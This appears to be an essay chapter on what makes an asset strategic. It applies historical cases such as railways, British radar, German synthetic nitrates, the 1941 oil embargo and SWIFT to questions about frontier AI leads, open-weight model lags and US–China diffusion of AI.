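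Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he publishes the loss curve of Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Loss alone would therefore miss most of the progress between the two models.

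Measures of capability also show an acceleration, but it started earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments that another pseudonymous writer began that year and has kept adding to, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and the company led the field for a while. Anthropic caught up and took the lead after its own rate roughly doubled in late 2025. The writer suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times.

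If so, a major new training method gave OpenAI an advantage for about a year, and then a competitor overtook it. That is a valuable head start but a weak barrier to entry. Even if AI speeds up research, a lead will grow only if the leader's research speeds up more than everyone else's.

### Copying and the open-weight lag

AI developers find it harder to keep their knowledge secret than makers of stealth fighters do. Researchers have published many of the basic methods, and they take what they know with them when they change jobs. In 2023, researchers left Meta's AI laboratory for Mistral, a French start-up, in what SemiAnalysis calls the "Mistral exodus". A few people who have trained a large model seem to know far more of what is needed to build another than a few fighter engineers would. Companies also sometimes help competitors on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, whom Mowshowitz quotes,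 accepted that publishing the loss figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

The lag of open-weight models is one measure of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the time since a public closed model first scored as high as an open-weight model on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had scored higher since. Lags at release were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

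Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and in October 2026 it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the answers by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable. The lag in practical use may therefore be longer than three months.

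The trend over time depends heavily on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the gap widest, at nearly ten months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while the LessWrong post finds it narrowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 one month later. A single release can evidently change the estimated gap, so a change of a few weeks is weak evidence of a trend.

The open-weight lag is also an imperfect measure of the gap between the United States and China. Both countries have closed and open-weight models, and by Raschka's measure the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. That difference reflects which companies choose to release their weights more than which country is ahead. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Part of the Chinese lag may also come from a shortage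 of advanced chips rather than from the leaders' head start.

### Why a few months can matter

The value of a three-month lead depends on how much models improve in that time, so the gap in what models can do can grow even if the lag stays constant. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The best closed models had gained those 31 points in at most 93 days. If they had improved twice as fast, a follower with the same lag would have been 62 points behind.

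A short lead is most valuable when a new ability can be used quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A government or company that gets such an ability three months before its rivals has three months to find and fix its own weaknesses, or to attack theirs. A three-month lead in shipbuilding would be worth far less, because a shipyard cannot build many ships in that time.

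The commercial advantage is smaller, though real. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and that many customers pay for the best one. Costs then fall sharply once an open model can do the same task. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Opus, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Interconnects also counts four substantial providers of closed models, about the number at which Krugman expects excess profits to disappear. So far, frontier AI is much less like his market for a single airliner than like a market in which several firms can afford to keep competing.

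A follower three months behind the leader will get AI research assistants three months later and can then use them to speed up its own work. The leader pulls away only if it gains so much in those months that the follower can't keep the lag from growing. A country that stops copying or runs short of compute could fall further behind, but the record of open-weight models up to December 2026 shows no sign that this has happened to the leading Chinese developers.

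Ding and Dafoe expect military leads in AI to be short where armed forces build directly on open civilian research, as in recognising objects in reconnaissance images or planning supplies, and longer where AI has to work inside a complex weapon. A rival air force can quickly download a model, but it still has to make the model work reliably with an aircraft's sensors, engines and flight software, and nobody publishes how to do that.

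## Spillovers across an economy and a military

An asset that fits the infrastructure logic raises the productivity of many other sectors or military systems, so whoever develops it gets only part of the gain and invests too little. Electricity and railways are standard examples. Ding and Dafoe think this logic is the most important of the three for AI, although governments have worried more about who supplies the chips.

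An asset can be widely used without being strategic in this sense. Chips go into phones, cars and missiles, but Ding and Dafoe cite a 1988 study that found chip firms captured most of the spillovers from their own research. If so, those firms already had good reason to invest.

The gain also has to stay mostly within the country. A railway in Ohio does little for factories in Prussia, whereas a medical discovery published in a journal can help patients anywhere. Technical know-how falls in between, since it still spreads more easily to nearby firms than to firms overseas. But Ding and Dafoe cite an estimate that distance now weakens these spillovers by 20 percent less than it once did.

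Some spillovers pass between civilian and military users, and neither side has much reason to consider the other. The Pentagon paid for ARPAnet, an early computer network, to keep information flowing after a nuclear attack. ARPAnet helped create the internet, which its planners had not foreseen. Fibre optics spread in the other direction, from commercial communications to missile guidance.

### What the railways were worth

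In 1964 the economist Robert Fogel estimated that, without railways, the United States would have lost only 2.7 percent of its gross national product in 1890 to higher transport costs. He worked out what it would have cost to use canals, rivers and wagons instead.

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) measures each county's "market access", which is roughly the combined size of all the markets the county can trade with, where a market counts for less the more it costs to reach. The paper uses this measure because simply comparing counties with and without railways would be misleading. Companies may have laid track where they already expected growth, and a new line also affects places far from it. For example, a new bridge 300 miles away can raise a county's market access without any new track in the county.

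Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped the railways and waterways, calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and compared changes in market access with changes in the value of farmland from 1870 to 1890. Land values are a good measure of the benefit because farmers will pay more for a field if they can sell its wheat in Chicago. The study estimates that removing all the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 percent, and that more canals and better country roads could have offset little of the loss. Because farmland was only one part of the economy, the loss for the country as a whole was 3.2 percent, close to Fogel's figure.

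Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, found a much larger effect by looking at manufacturing. In the average county, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. Under the study's assumptions, another dollar of inputs would have produced about $1.25 of goods. Firms were too small, perhaps because they couldn't borrow or because they kept their prices high. The railways didn't remove these obstacles, but they gave firms more customers and cheaper supplies. Firms expanded, and the country gained about 25 cents for each extra dollar of inputs they used.

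On this account, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower without railways. Adding Fogel's 2.7 percent for transport costs brings the total to 8.2 percent, about three times his estimate. The 5.5 percent loss rises to 27 percent if one assumes that fewer people would have settled in the United States without railways. These two figures are so far apart that quoting either alone would be misleading. The larger one is probably more relevant to rivalry between states, however, because workers who migrate add to the power of the country they move to.

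Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that capital invested in the railways returned 48 percent a year to society, and that the railways themselves captured only 7 percent of that return. Their private return was therefore about 3.4 percent (0.07 × 48), compared with 8 percent on the average mortgage. Investors had reason to consider only this small share of the benefit. That doesn't show that too little was built, because companies built the network anyway, some with large grants of public land.

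### Radar in two air forces

Armed services can also neglect benefits that fall outside their own missions. Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan were working on radar by the early 1930s, and Germany was ahead technically. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), German and American prototypes in 1939 were better than almost all British sets. Chain Home, the row of radar stations along the British coast, was already considered obsolete. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* describes it as a dead-end technology with serious shortcomings.

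The German navy had an excellent radar for early warning of aircraft but never told the air force about it. When the air force found out, the navy tried to disrupt the air force's dealings with the firm that made the equipment. Two days after Britain declared war, British bombers raided Germany. German radar detected them, but no fighters took off because German leaders had not set up liaison between the radar units, the fighter units and their commanders.

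Britain had spent the previous years working on this problem. Radar stations telephoned their reports to a central room, where staff plotted them on a large map and combined overlapping reports into a single numbered track. They passed each track to the regional headquarters that needed it, and local controllers directed the pilots by radio. Before the war, commanders considered it excellent if 30 to 50 percent of fighter sorties met the enemy. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, the average was around 90 percent.

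Rivalry between the services was only one reason for the German failure. Germany was also preparing to attack, so it put more effort into radio for coordinating its own forces, while Britain feared bombers and badly needed a warning system. Still, the navy's secrecy fits the infrastructure logic very well. The navy's job was to protect ships, and it gained nothing by helping the air force protect cities, so someone above both services had to care about the combined result.

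### The Pentagon's programming languages

The Pentagon had a similar problem with software in the 1980s. Its weapon systems used some 400 programming languages and variants. A programmer who knew one system might be unable to work on another, and code written for a ship could seldom be reused in an aircraft. Software problems raised costs, delayed weapons and led to the cancellation of entire programmes.

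In 1990 the Pentagon listed software production among the 20 technologies most essential to its weapons. It had also identified a common programming language, Ada, as a solution to its software problems. But Ding and Dafoe report that the budget of the office responsible for introducing Ada never exceeded $7 million a year, and that software research was the first thing cut when defence spending fell in the late 1980s.

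The services fiercely resisted the common standards. When the Secretary of Defense's office called contractors together to enforce them, the Air Force sent nobody, which effectively exempted the advanced tactical fighter, one of the five largest military software projects of the time. The Air Force's behaviour made sense because it would have borne the cost and delay of changing its own project, while much of the benefit would have gone to the Army, the Navy and future programmes.

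Even with better discipline, Ada would have made it harder for the military to borrow from civilian programmers, because it was a special military language. This was a serious flaw when commercial software was improving much faster than military software. One official in the Secretary's office admitted that the Pentagon would have done better to choose any existing language. Senior leaders can solve the coordination problem and still choose the wrong standard, so they have good reason to start with what civilian firms already use.

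### Spread or invention?

Railways and electricity raise the question of whether a country competing with other states gains more by inventing an important technology or by using it widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that wide use matters more. His theory covers general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, apply to most sectors and work together with other inventions.

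Ding argues against the "leading-sector" view, which holds that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. In this view, the country invents first, keeps its inventions to itself for as long as it can, and prospers on near-monopoly profits. This is essentially the cumulative logic applied to a whole economy.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, covers his historical cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because machinery spread through many of its industries, not because it dominated one. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread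 faster and further through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

The mechanism is mainly education. A few brilliant inventors can create a technology, but thousands of competent engineers have to adapt it for sawmills, banks and hospitals. British mechanics' institutes held evening lectures to train such people, and American universities later offered degrees in computer science. Ding calls these arrangements "skill infrastructure". He also tests the idea statistically by comparing training in software engineering with the spread of computers across a wider group of countries.

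Wei and Solingen, two of the reviewers, object that Ding does not specify beforehand which institutions will work. After a technology has spread well, one can always find a school or association that seems to deserve the credit. Ding concedes that the institutions' form has changed from one period to the next, but says their function has stayed the same. This describes the past fairly, but it gives an education minister very little guidance on which institutions to support.

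Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States. He points to its much smaller population, but puts even more weight on its culture and politics, which he considers complacent and blames for the lack of economic reform. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japan reached 71 percent of American GDP and about 85 percent of American GDP per head. These figures can't both use the same measure. By Ding's own account, Japan had about half as many people, so 71 percent of American GDP would mean roughly 142 percent per head. The 71 percent probably reflects a strong yen. Japan would have needed about twice America's output per person to match its GDP, and we don't need a theory of technology to explain why it fell short. Kang's point about population doesn't refute Ding, who is concerned with productivity as well as size,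 but it makes Japan a weaker case for his theory than it first appears.

The German and American comparison is stronger, though also open to doubt. America had more land, more people and a larger home market than Germany, all of which would have helped it whatever its engineers knew. There have been only three or four industrial revolutions to study, too few to separate these causes cleanly. Ding has shown that leading in the most glamorous industry isn't enough to overtake a rival, but it is less certain that better diffusion made the difference each time.

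### Where the firm's own incentive ends

Ding's theory needs one addition before it fits the formula from his work with Dafoe, because an economy-wide gain from adoption can be enormous without being an externality. A firm that adopts a useful technology usually keeps much of the benefit. If a bakery saves $50,000 a year by using AI to plan its deliveries, it has enough reason to do so without government encouragement.

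Firms may invest too little in the training, reorganisation and complementary inventions that surround adoption, because others get some of the benefit. A firm that trains its staff may lose them to a competitor, as the bakery lost its apprentices. A firm that spends two years working out how to reorganise its work around AI teaches others what to copy and what to avoid. Someone who invents a complementary device may make the original technology far more valuable without being able to charge for that added value. The steam turbine, for instance, followed the dynamo by about a decade and was crucial to the spread of electric power in factories.

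Officials can also look for spillovers in too few industries. Around 1990, four influential American reports named biotechnology as critical but focused mostly on its medical uses. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, recommended that Congress consider moving money from basic biomedical research, where private efforts were doing well, to uses in agriculture, chemicals and waste treatment. Ding and Dafoe regard biotechnology as a set of techniques rather than an industry. AI is also a set of techniques, and defining the "AI sector" as a few model developers would leave out most of AI's possible effects.

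### The United States and China

Someone who believes in leading sectors will ask which country has the best AI models, while someone who believes in diffusion will ask how many firms, offices and military units use good models for important work.

Suppose that a country's gain from AI is the quality of its models multiplied by the share of suitable work in which people use them. Country A has models of quality 100 and uses them in 10 percent of that work, for a gain of 10. Country B has models of quality 80 but uses them in 30 percent, for a gain of 24. To match B, A would have to raise either the quality of its models from 100 to 240 or its use of them from 10 to 24 percent.

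The best Chinese models trail the best closed models by a few months, so the actual situation looks more like this example than like a monopoly. When two countries have models of similar quality, most of the difference in their gains must come from their use of the models. Open-weight models strengthen this point because a hospital in Ohio can download a Chinese model as easily as a hospital in Wuhan can.

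Ding's comparison of the two countries favours the United States. China has risen quickly on the usual measures of invention, such as research spending, scientific publications and patents. But Ding found that it still trailed in software engineering skills, adoption by businesses and the use of information technology generally. In October 2025 he still considered the United States well positioned to win the race to spread AI. China's GDP was then around 65 percent of America's, and the gap in productivity was wider.

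American developers were also ahead in the best models, so both theories predicted an advantage for the same country. We therefore can't yet use the AI rivalry to judge which theory is right. A better test would be a period of several years in which one country had the better models and the other used AI more. If productivity grew faster in the country that used AI more, that would be good evidence for the diffusion theory.

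Even then, the answer would depend on how people measured use. The historian Victor Seow, in his contribution to the same reviews, asks whose metrics decide that a technology has spread successfully. A survey of firms counts a bank as an AI user whether one analyst asks a chatbot for help with emails or the bank has rebuilt its loan department around AI. Two countries could therefore report the same adoption rate even if AI affected ten times as much work in one as in the other. Asking workers how often they use AI and for which tasks would capture some of this difference, and measuring time saved or output per hour would be better still. Governments with adoption targets are the least reliable judges, because they have a strong incentive to count even minor uses.

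Armed forces also cannot simply buy what civilian firms use and switch it on. A Pentagon advisory board warned in 2016 that the department had not adapted its procedures to adopt autonomous systems quickly. Ding and Dafoe also cite a 2020 submission to a US commission on AI, which described military AI projects as cut off from the best civilian practice. Both warnings predate today's models, but they describe the same weakness as in the Ada years, when projects were separate, used different tools and borrowed little from outside. An air force with a slightly worse model than its rival's might well be better off if it had a good way of getting the model to its squadrons, as Britain was with Chain Home.

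### Policy for a technology that has to spread

If Ding is right, governments should spend less effort on keeping inventions from leaking and more on training people to use them. He supports the CHIPS and Science Act's programmes for scientific and technical workers, provided the government fully implements them. He also thinks turning away Chinese students, who add to the number of AI engineers in America, is self-destructive.

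His advice on students depends on what they do after graduating. A Chinese graduate who joins a firm in Chicago spreads skills through the American economy, while one who returns to Shenzhen spreads them through the Chinese one. The effect on the rivalry depends on how many stay, which a government can influence through its visa rules. Turning all of them away keeps skills from reaching China but also loses the graduates who would have stayed, so it is a poor choice if most would have.

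Ding and Dafoe also cite research on six general-purpose technologies that found that large, long-term government investment was needed to speed up their commercial development. This is a stronger argument for public spending on AI research and training than for subsidies to particular AI companies, several of which now raise money on a scale that few governments can match. Governments can also slow the spread of a technology themselves. Wei and Solingen point to political "firewalls", such as the Trump administration's efforts to block renewable energy. A licensing rule can likewise keep AI out of clinics more effectively than any shortage of engineers.

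Drezner doubts that politicians can use the theory at all, because they would have to recognise a general-purpose technology early and then wait decades for the reward. In 1987 Robert Solow complained that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came only in the following decade. Ding answers that researchers can identify likely candidates sooner, for example by counting how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. This answer seems adequate for AI, whose breadth few people now dispute. The political problem is harder, because a subsidy for one industry earns the gratitude of a small group, while better technical colleges benefit people who mostly don't know they will gain.

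### When the technology can do the engineers' work

In writing this history, Ding assumes that people have to learn a new technology before it can spread. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different, because it can replace workers and might drive its own diffusion. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, but an AI agent can already write software that connects it to a company's records. A more capable agent might study how an office works and reorganise much of it.

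In that case, the shortage of trained engineers would matter less, and the country with the best models could quickly use them across its economy. Inventing the technology and spreading it would be less separate. Systems that do research would strengthen this effect, because the country that controlled them could produce better models and also many of the complementary inventions that used to take decades. In the invented example, A's models might go from 100 to 300 while B was still training people to use the old ones, and A's gain would rise to 30 without any wider use.

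This would make AI research an unusually powerful leading sector, and it is the best reason to doubt that AI will follow the same path as electricity. But better models do not remove every delay. Factories still have to install new machines, drugs have to go through trials, and managers have to trust a system enough to let it act. The effect is likely to be largest in software and other work done entirely on computers, where a firm can change its methods in weeks. The older pattern should last longer in construction, farming and most of what an army does.

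Faster spread would not necessarily favour the inventor's country. If an AI agent can install itself in an American company with little help, it can do the same in a Chinese company that has access to it. Skills would then do less than they once did to keep a general-purpose technology's benefits at home, and the rivalrous part of the gain would depend more on who could obtain the models and enough compute to run them.

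## Dependence on foreign suppliers

A country that relies on foreigners for something essential gives them power over it. The economist Albert Hirschman developed this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), where he defined dependence as the part of a country's welfare that its trading partners can take away. Barry Eichengreen, another economist, writes that the book got one brief summary in a political science journal and that other economists rarely cited it, though it is now back in fashion.

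Hirschman described an "influence effect", in which a powerful state arranges its trade so that a disruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Suppose a small country sells 60 percent of its exports to a large neighbour, but those goods make up only 2 percent of the neighbour's imports. Stopping the trade would cause a slump in the small country and do little harm to the large one. The large country can therefore win concessions without ever stopping the trade.

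Hirschman looked at how concentrated a country's trade was overall. Ding and Dafoe look at particular goods, because a country can trade widely and still have a single source for one vital material. They also count suppliers that might fail unintentionally, because of political instability or a natural disaster. Since 1990, for example, Russia and South Africa have produced 90 percent of the world's platinum. But if an earthquake cut two enemies' oil supplies equally, the loss would not be rivalrous, because neither would gain on the other.

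### When a supplier has leverage

A supplier can put serious pressure on a buyer if the buyer needs the good for something essential, few others sell it, a substitute would take a long time to develop, and the buyer's stocks are small. The supplier must also be able to bear losing the sales. Rare earths and the machines that make advanced chips meet several of these conditions today.

In an invented example, a country uses 100 units of a material every month and imports 80 of them. It has 480 units in stock and would need 18 months to build factories for a substitute. If the imports stop, the stock replaces them for six months (480 ÷ 80). That leaves a gap of 12 months in which the country has only the 20 units a month that it makes itself. It could have narrowed the gap in several ways:

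| Preparation | Stock lasts | Substitute takes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Twice the stock | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| A second supplier that keeps sending 40 units a month | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| A substitute that is already half developed | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |

Rationing helps too. The unprepared country's stock of 480 units and its home production give it 840 units over the 18 months, or about 47 a month. If it rations from the first day, it can get through if hospitals and arms factories need only 40 a month, but not if they need 60. An official judging how dangerous a dependence is should therefore ask how much of the use is essential.

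A supplier that cuts off the buyer gives up 80 units of sales a month. This loss is minor if the buyer takes 5 percent of the supplier's output, but serious if it takes half. The supplier may also lose the customer permanently, since the buyer will have its own factories after 18 months. Cutting off supplies also uses up the supplier's leverage, which a credible threat can preserve.

Firms have some reason to prepare for a cut-off in foreign supplies, but not enough. A manufacturer that stores six months' supply of a part pays for the warehouse, while much of the benefit goes to the army and other firms that need its products. The manufacturer may also suspect that the government would requisition the stock in a crisis. The externality in the dependency logic is the difference between the firm's loss from a cut-off and the country's loss.

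The logic of dependence applies best to things a country uses up or has to keep replacing. Ding and Dafoe contrast these with nuclear weapons and stealth technology, which a state does not have to keep buying. By the same reasoning, a company depends more on a foreign AI model it accesses over the internet than on an open-weight model it has downloaded.

### Chilean nitrates and German chemistry

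Explosives such as TNT require nitric acid, and before the First World War chemists made most of it from saltpetre, a mineral nitrate. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates. In 1903 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned that a great power able to stop exports from Chile's few harbours could leave its opponent almost incapable of fighting. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) quotes the warning and describes what happened when it came true.

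In 1913 Germany consumed 222,500 tons of nitrogen in various compounds, much of it as fertiliser. Chilean saltpetre supplied 116,000 tons, or 52 percent. The Haber-Bosch process, a new method of making ammonia from the nitrogen in air, supplied 4,000 tons, less than 2 percent. Mike Sutton writes in *Chemistry World* that Germany's pre-war planners ignored the process completely.

Germany had counted on a quick victory. After the advance on Paris failed in September 1914, its army needed far more explosives than it had planned for. The army captured more than 20,000 tons of saltpetre that the retreating Belgians had left at Antwerp, but Germany had used that much every ten days in peacetime. On 8 December the Royal Navy defeated the German squadron in the South Atlantic, and direct nitrate shipments from Chile ended. Germany's share of the Chilean nitrate market was 32.9 percent in 1913 and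 zero from 1915 onwards, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

By then German chemists had begun to replace the imports. In September 1914 the chemical company BASF agreed to make 5,000 tons of sodium nitrate a month by April 1915. The government added a subsidy of six million marks to expand ammonia production, and in May 1915, five months after the naval defeat, BASF began producing concentrated nitric acid from its ammonia. For some time, however, the arms factories relied heavily on an older method, which made cyanamide from coal, lime and nitrogen. German cyanamide production grew about twentyfold during the war. Ammonia production by the Haber-Bosch process rose from 20 tons a day in late 1913 to 650 tons a day at the end of the war.

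One of the substitutes created a new dependence on platinum, the usual catalyst for turning ammonia into nitric acid. The platinum had come from the Ural Mountains in Russia, which was now an enemy. BASF's chemists got around the shortage by finding iron-based catalysts.

The blockade stopped the shipments, yet Germany fought for almost four more years. Ding and Dafoe note that without synthetic nitrogen it might have lost much earlier. Other countries that hope to improvise can draw the wrong lesson from how quickly Germany switched, because it already had a working process before the war. Fritz Haber's laboratory demonstrated the process in 1909, BASF spent four years solving the engineering problems, and its first factory began running in September 1913. If Britain had imposed the same blockade in 1905, German chemists would have had very little to expand. A small plant that loses money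 in peacetime can therefore be worth more than a large stockpile, because engineers can copy a working plant.

Even with substitutes, the nitrogen Germany used in shells could not be used as fertilizer, which probably made its food shortage worse. When Britain cut off Germany's nitrate supply, it gave up no nitrate sales of its own. Chile's exporters lost their German customers, although the United States' share of their trade grew from 17 percent in 1913 to 57 percent in 1918. A country that controls the sea route can therefore cut off a buyer largely at the seller's expense.

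### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan depended on the United States for 80 percent of its oil when Washington imposed an embargo in 1941. Ding and Dafoe, citing research on interwar American strategy, write that the United States had deliberately created this dependence and that the embargo had devastating effects on Japan's armed forces. Industrial countries use so much oil that it is difficult to stockpile enough.

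Japan did not give in. In December 1941 it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and it soon invaded the Dutch East Indies, which had the oil it needed. The embargo was only one cause of the war, since Japan was already fighting in China and wanted to dominate the region. But it gave Japanese leaders a deadline. A country living off its stocks gets weaker every month, so leaders who expect to fight eventually have good reason to start while they still have fuel. In the invented example above, they would have six months.

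Germany could replace Chilean nitrate with synthetic nitrate. Japan had no comparable substitute for American oil, but its army and navy could seize oil elsewhere. The 1941 embargo weakened Japan but failed badly at restraining it. The conditions that make an embargo most painful can also make it most dangerous, especially when the target is well armed and the goods are within its reach. An embargo meant to prevent war should leave the target a way to regain its supplies that its leaders would prefer to fighting.

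### Machine tools and rayon

Governments have to find dangerous dependencies in peacetime, before anybody exploits them. Ding and Dafoe give two cases from the 1980s in which the US government misjudged its dependence on foreign suppliers.

The US government's decision in 1986 to treat all machine tools as strategic, including standard ones, was a false positive. To make the United States less vulnerable, Washington negotiated agreements under which Japan and other countries limited their machine tool exports to the United States for five years. But the agreements also kept new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain from expanding, just as they were beginning to reduce American dependence on Japan for some types of machine tools.

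Ding and Dafoe think analysts should have focused on narrower products, such as machines for grinding ceramics and other non-metallic materials, where Japan did dominate American imports. Even for these products, a long-term policy might have proved unnecessary, because Japan's later economic troubles weakened its machine-tool industry.

Rayon fibre was a false negative, a strategic asset that officials had not recognised as one. In November 1988 the American clothing supplier Avtex announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre that manufacturers needed for missiles and rockets. The Pentagon could have approved other sources or adapted other fibres, but the remaining supply would have run out first. Officials and the aerospace industry eventually negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

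The danger came from relying on one producer, whatever its nationality. Avtex's factory was in the United States and no foreign government had threatened anything, but the company had no reason to consider the missile programme when it decided whether making rayon was still profitable.

The case is good but imperfect evidence of neglect. The government acted in time, and nobody knows how much harm a closure would have done. But officials learned of the problem only when the company announced it. The Pentagon's science board had concluded that year that neither the department nor industry could measure the scope of foreign dependence or identify the affected components. The official lists of critical technologies ranked items by their contribution to better weapons, so a fibre from a clothing supplier was unlikely to appear on them.

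### Hubs in global networks

The power Hirschman describes comes from trade between two countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that a state can also gain power from its position in a network that other countries use to deal with one another. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. A few nodes, called hubs, usually have far more ties than the rest. Network effects draw new users to the hubs, which makes the hubs harder to leave.

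A state with authority over a hub can exploit it by watching what passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a design by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham that let one observer see many people. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based near Brussels, shows how both effects work. Its network carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to make payments. European banks and American competitors of the bank that became Citibank set it up in 1973 because they worried about becoming dependent on that bank's messaging system. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016, nearly all the banks depended on SWIFT itself, which linked some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

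In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the data by subpoena. The demand was especially hard to refuse because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years, SWIFT secretly helped American investigators trace terrorist money.

Iran experienced the chokepoint effect in 2012. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions had used SWIFT in 2010. A US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT if it kept serving them, and the European Union then banned the service for the banks on its sanctions list. Iran's central bank and other major banks lost access to the international payment system, and Iran's negotiators later made lifting the ban a top priority in the talks over its nuclear programme. Farrell and Newman point out that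 if the United States and Europe could only have closed their own markets, Iran could have turned to banks elsewhere.

A state that controls a hub also needs suitable laws and institutions to exploit it. By one estimate, 70 percent of the world's web traffic passes through Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia, and American agencies can oblige internet companies to hand over information. But Farrell and Newman find that the United States had no comparable domestic means of making those companies shut other countries out. It had committed itself to an internet mostly free of government control, partly because it thought openness was good for democracy and American business. European privacy laws limit the data that internet companies may collect, so governments there have less data to examine.

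Farrell and Newman also expect states to need each other's help when a hub falls under several jurisdictions. They doubt that Washington could easily have forced SWIFT to drop Iran against united European opposition. Yet in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement, SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions even though the EU resisted new restrictions, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. European opposition may not have been very united, but the episode suggests that Washington needed European consent less than the theory implies.

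Farrell and Newman's account of hubs excludes commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no shared infrastructure. A buyer of ordinary wheat can switch to another seller, whereas a bank that loses access to SWIFT has to persuade its partners to use another system.

### Adaptation, evasion and overuse

Countries that are cut off by a supplier begin looking for alternatives at once, and other countries that fear the same treatment may join them. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications infrastructure on which international trade relied, and Germany responded by developing wireless. Adaptation can also remove the supplier's leverage permanently. By the end of the war, Germany had the capacity to make about 500,000 tons of nitrogen products a year for peacetime use without imports from Chile.

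Goods can also reach the target through third countries. *The Pressure of the Naval Blockade* (1915), published that November in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, reported that Germany had been able to get sulphur from Spain, Portugal and Sicily while Italy was neutral, but that these supplies stopped when Italy joined the Allies. The newspaper was on the Allied side and had reason to praise the blockade, so its admission that sulphur had got through is more believable than its claim that the supplies had stopped. The ease of evasion also depends on the goods, since a smuggler can carry the parts for a guidance system in a suitcase, but a fleet's fuel has to travel in tankers that a navy can find.

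A state that controls a hub is at particular risk of using it as a weapon too often. For example, a bank might stand to lose $500 million if it were shut out of a payment network, and be able to maintain an alternative for $20 million a year. If it puts the chance of exclusion at 1 percent a year, its expected annual loss is $5 million, so the alternative is not worth paying for. If new sanctions raise its estimate to 5 percent, the expected loss rises to $25 million and the alternative becomes worthwhile. Each use of the hub as a weapon may therefore seem to do the state little harm while giving more users a reason to leave.

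Hubs are hard to displace over the short to medium term. Banks may stay with an established payment network for a long time, because an alternative is of little use to them until other banks join it. After the American pressure of 2018, Germany's foreign minister began to discuss separate European payment channels, but Farrell and Newman were not sure that the EU could build the necessary institutions. A government can easily mistake this delay in leaving for proof that its sanctions have no long-term drawbacks.

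### Oil and the conflicts between the logics

Ding and Dafoe call oil the prototypical strategic asset because it fits all three logics. A few large companies dominate the industry, which is hard to enter. Oil's benefits extend far beyond the firms that sell it, to transport, manufacturing and armed forces. Countries that use oil also need a constant supply. In the First World War, the British set fire to oil fields and the Germans torpedoed freighters to keep fuel from each other's war industries.

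Policies that serve one logic can do harm under another. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, faced this problem before the First World War. Oil would make warships faster, more efficient and able to travel further, which would benefit all of Britain's armed forces. But Britain had plenty of its own coal and would have to import oil from distant countries.

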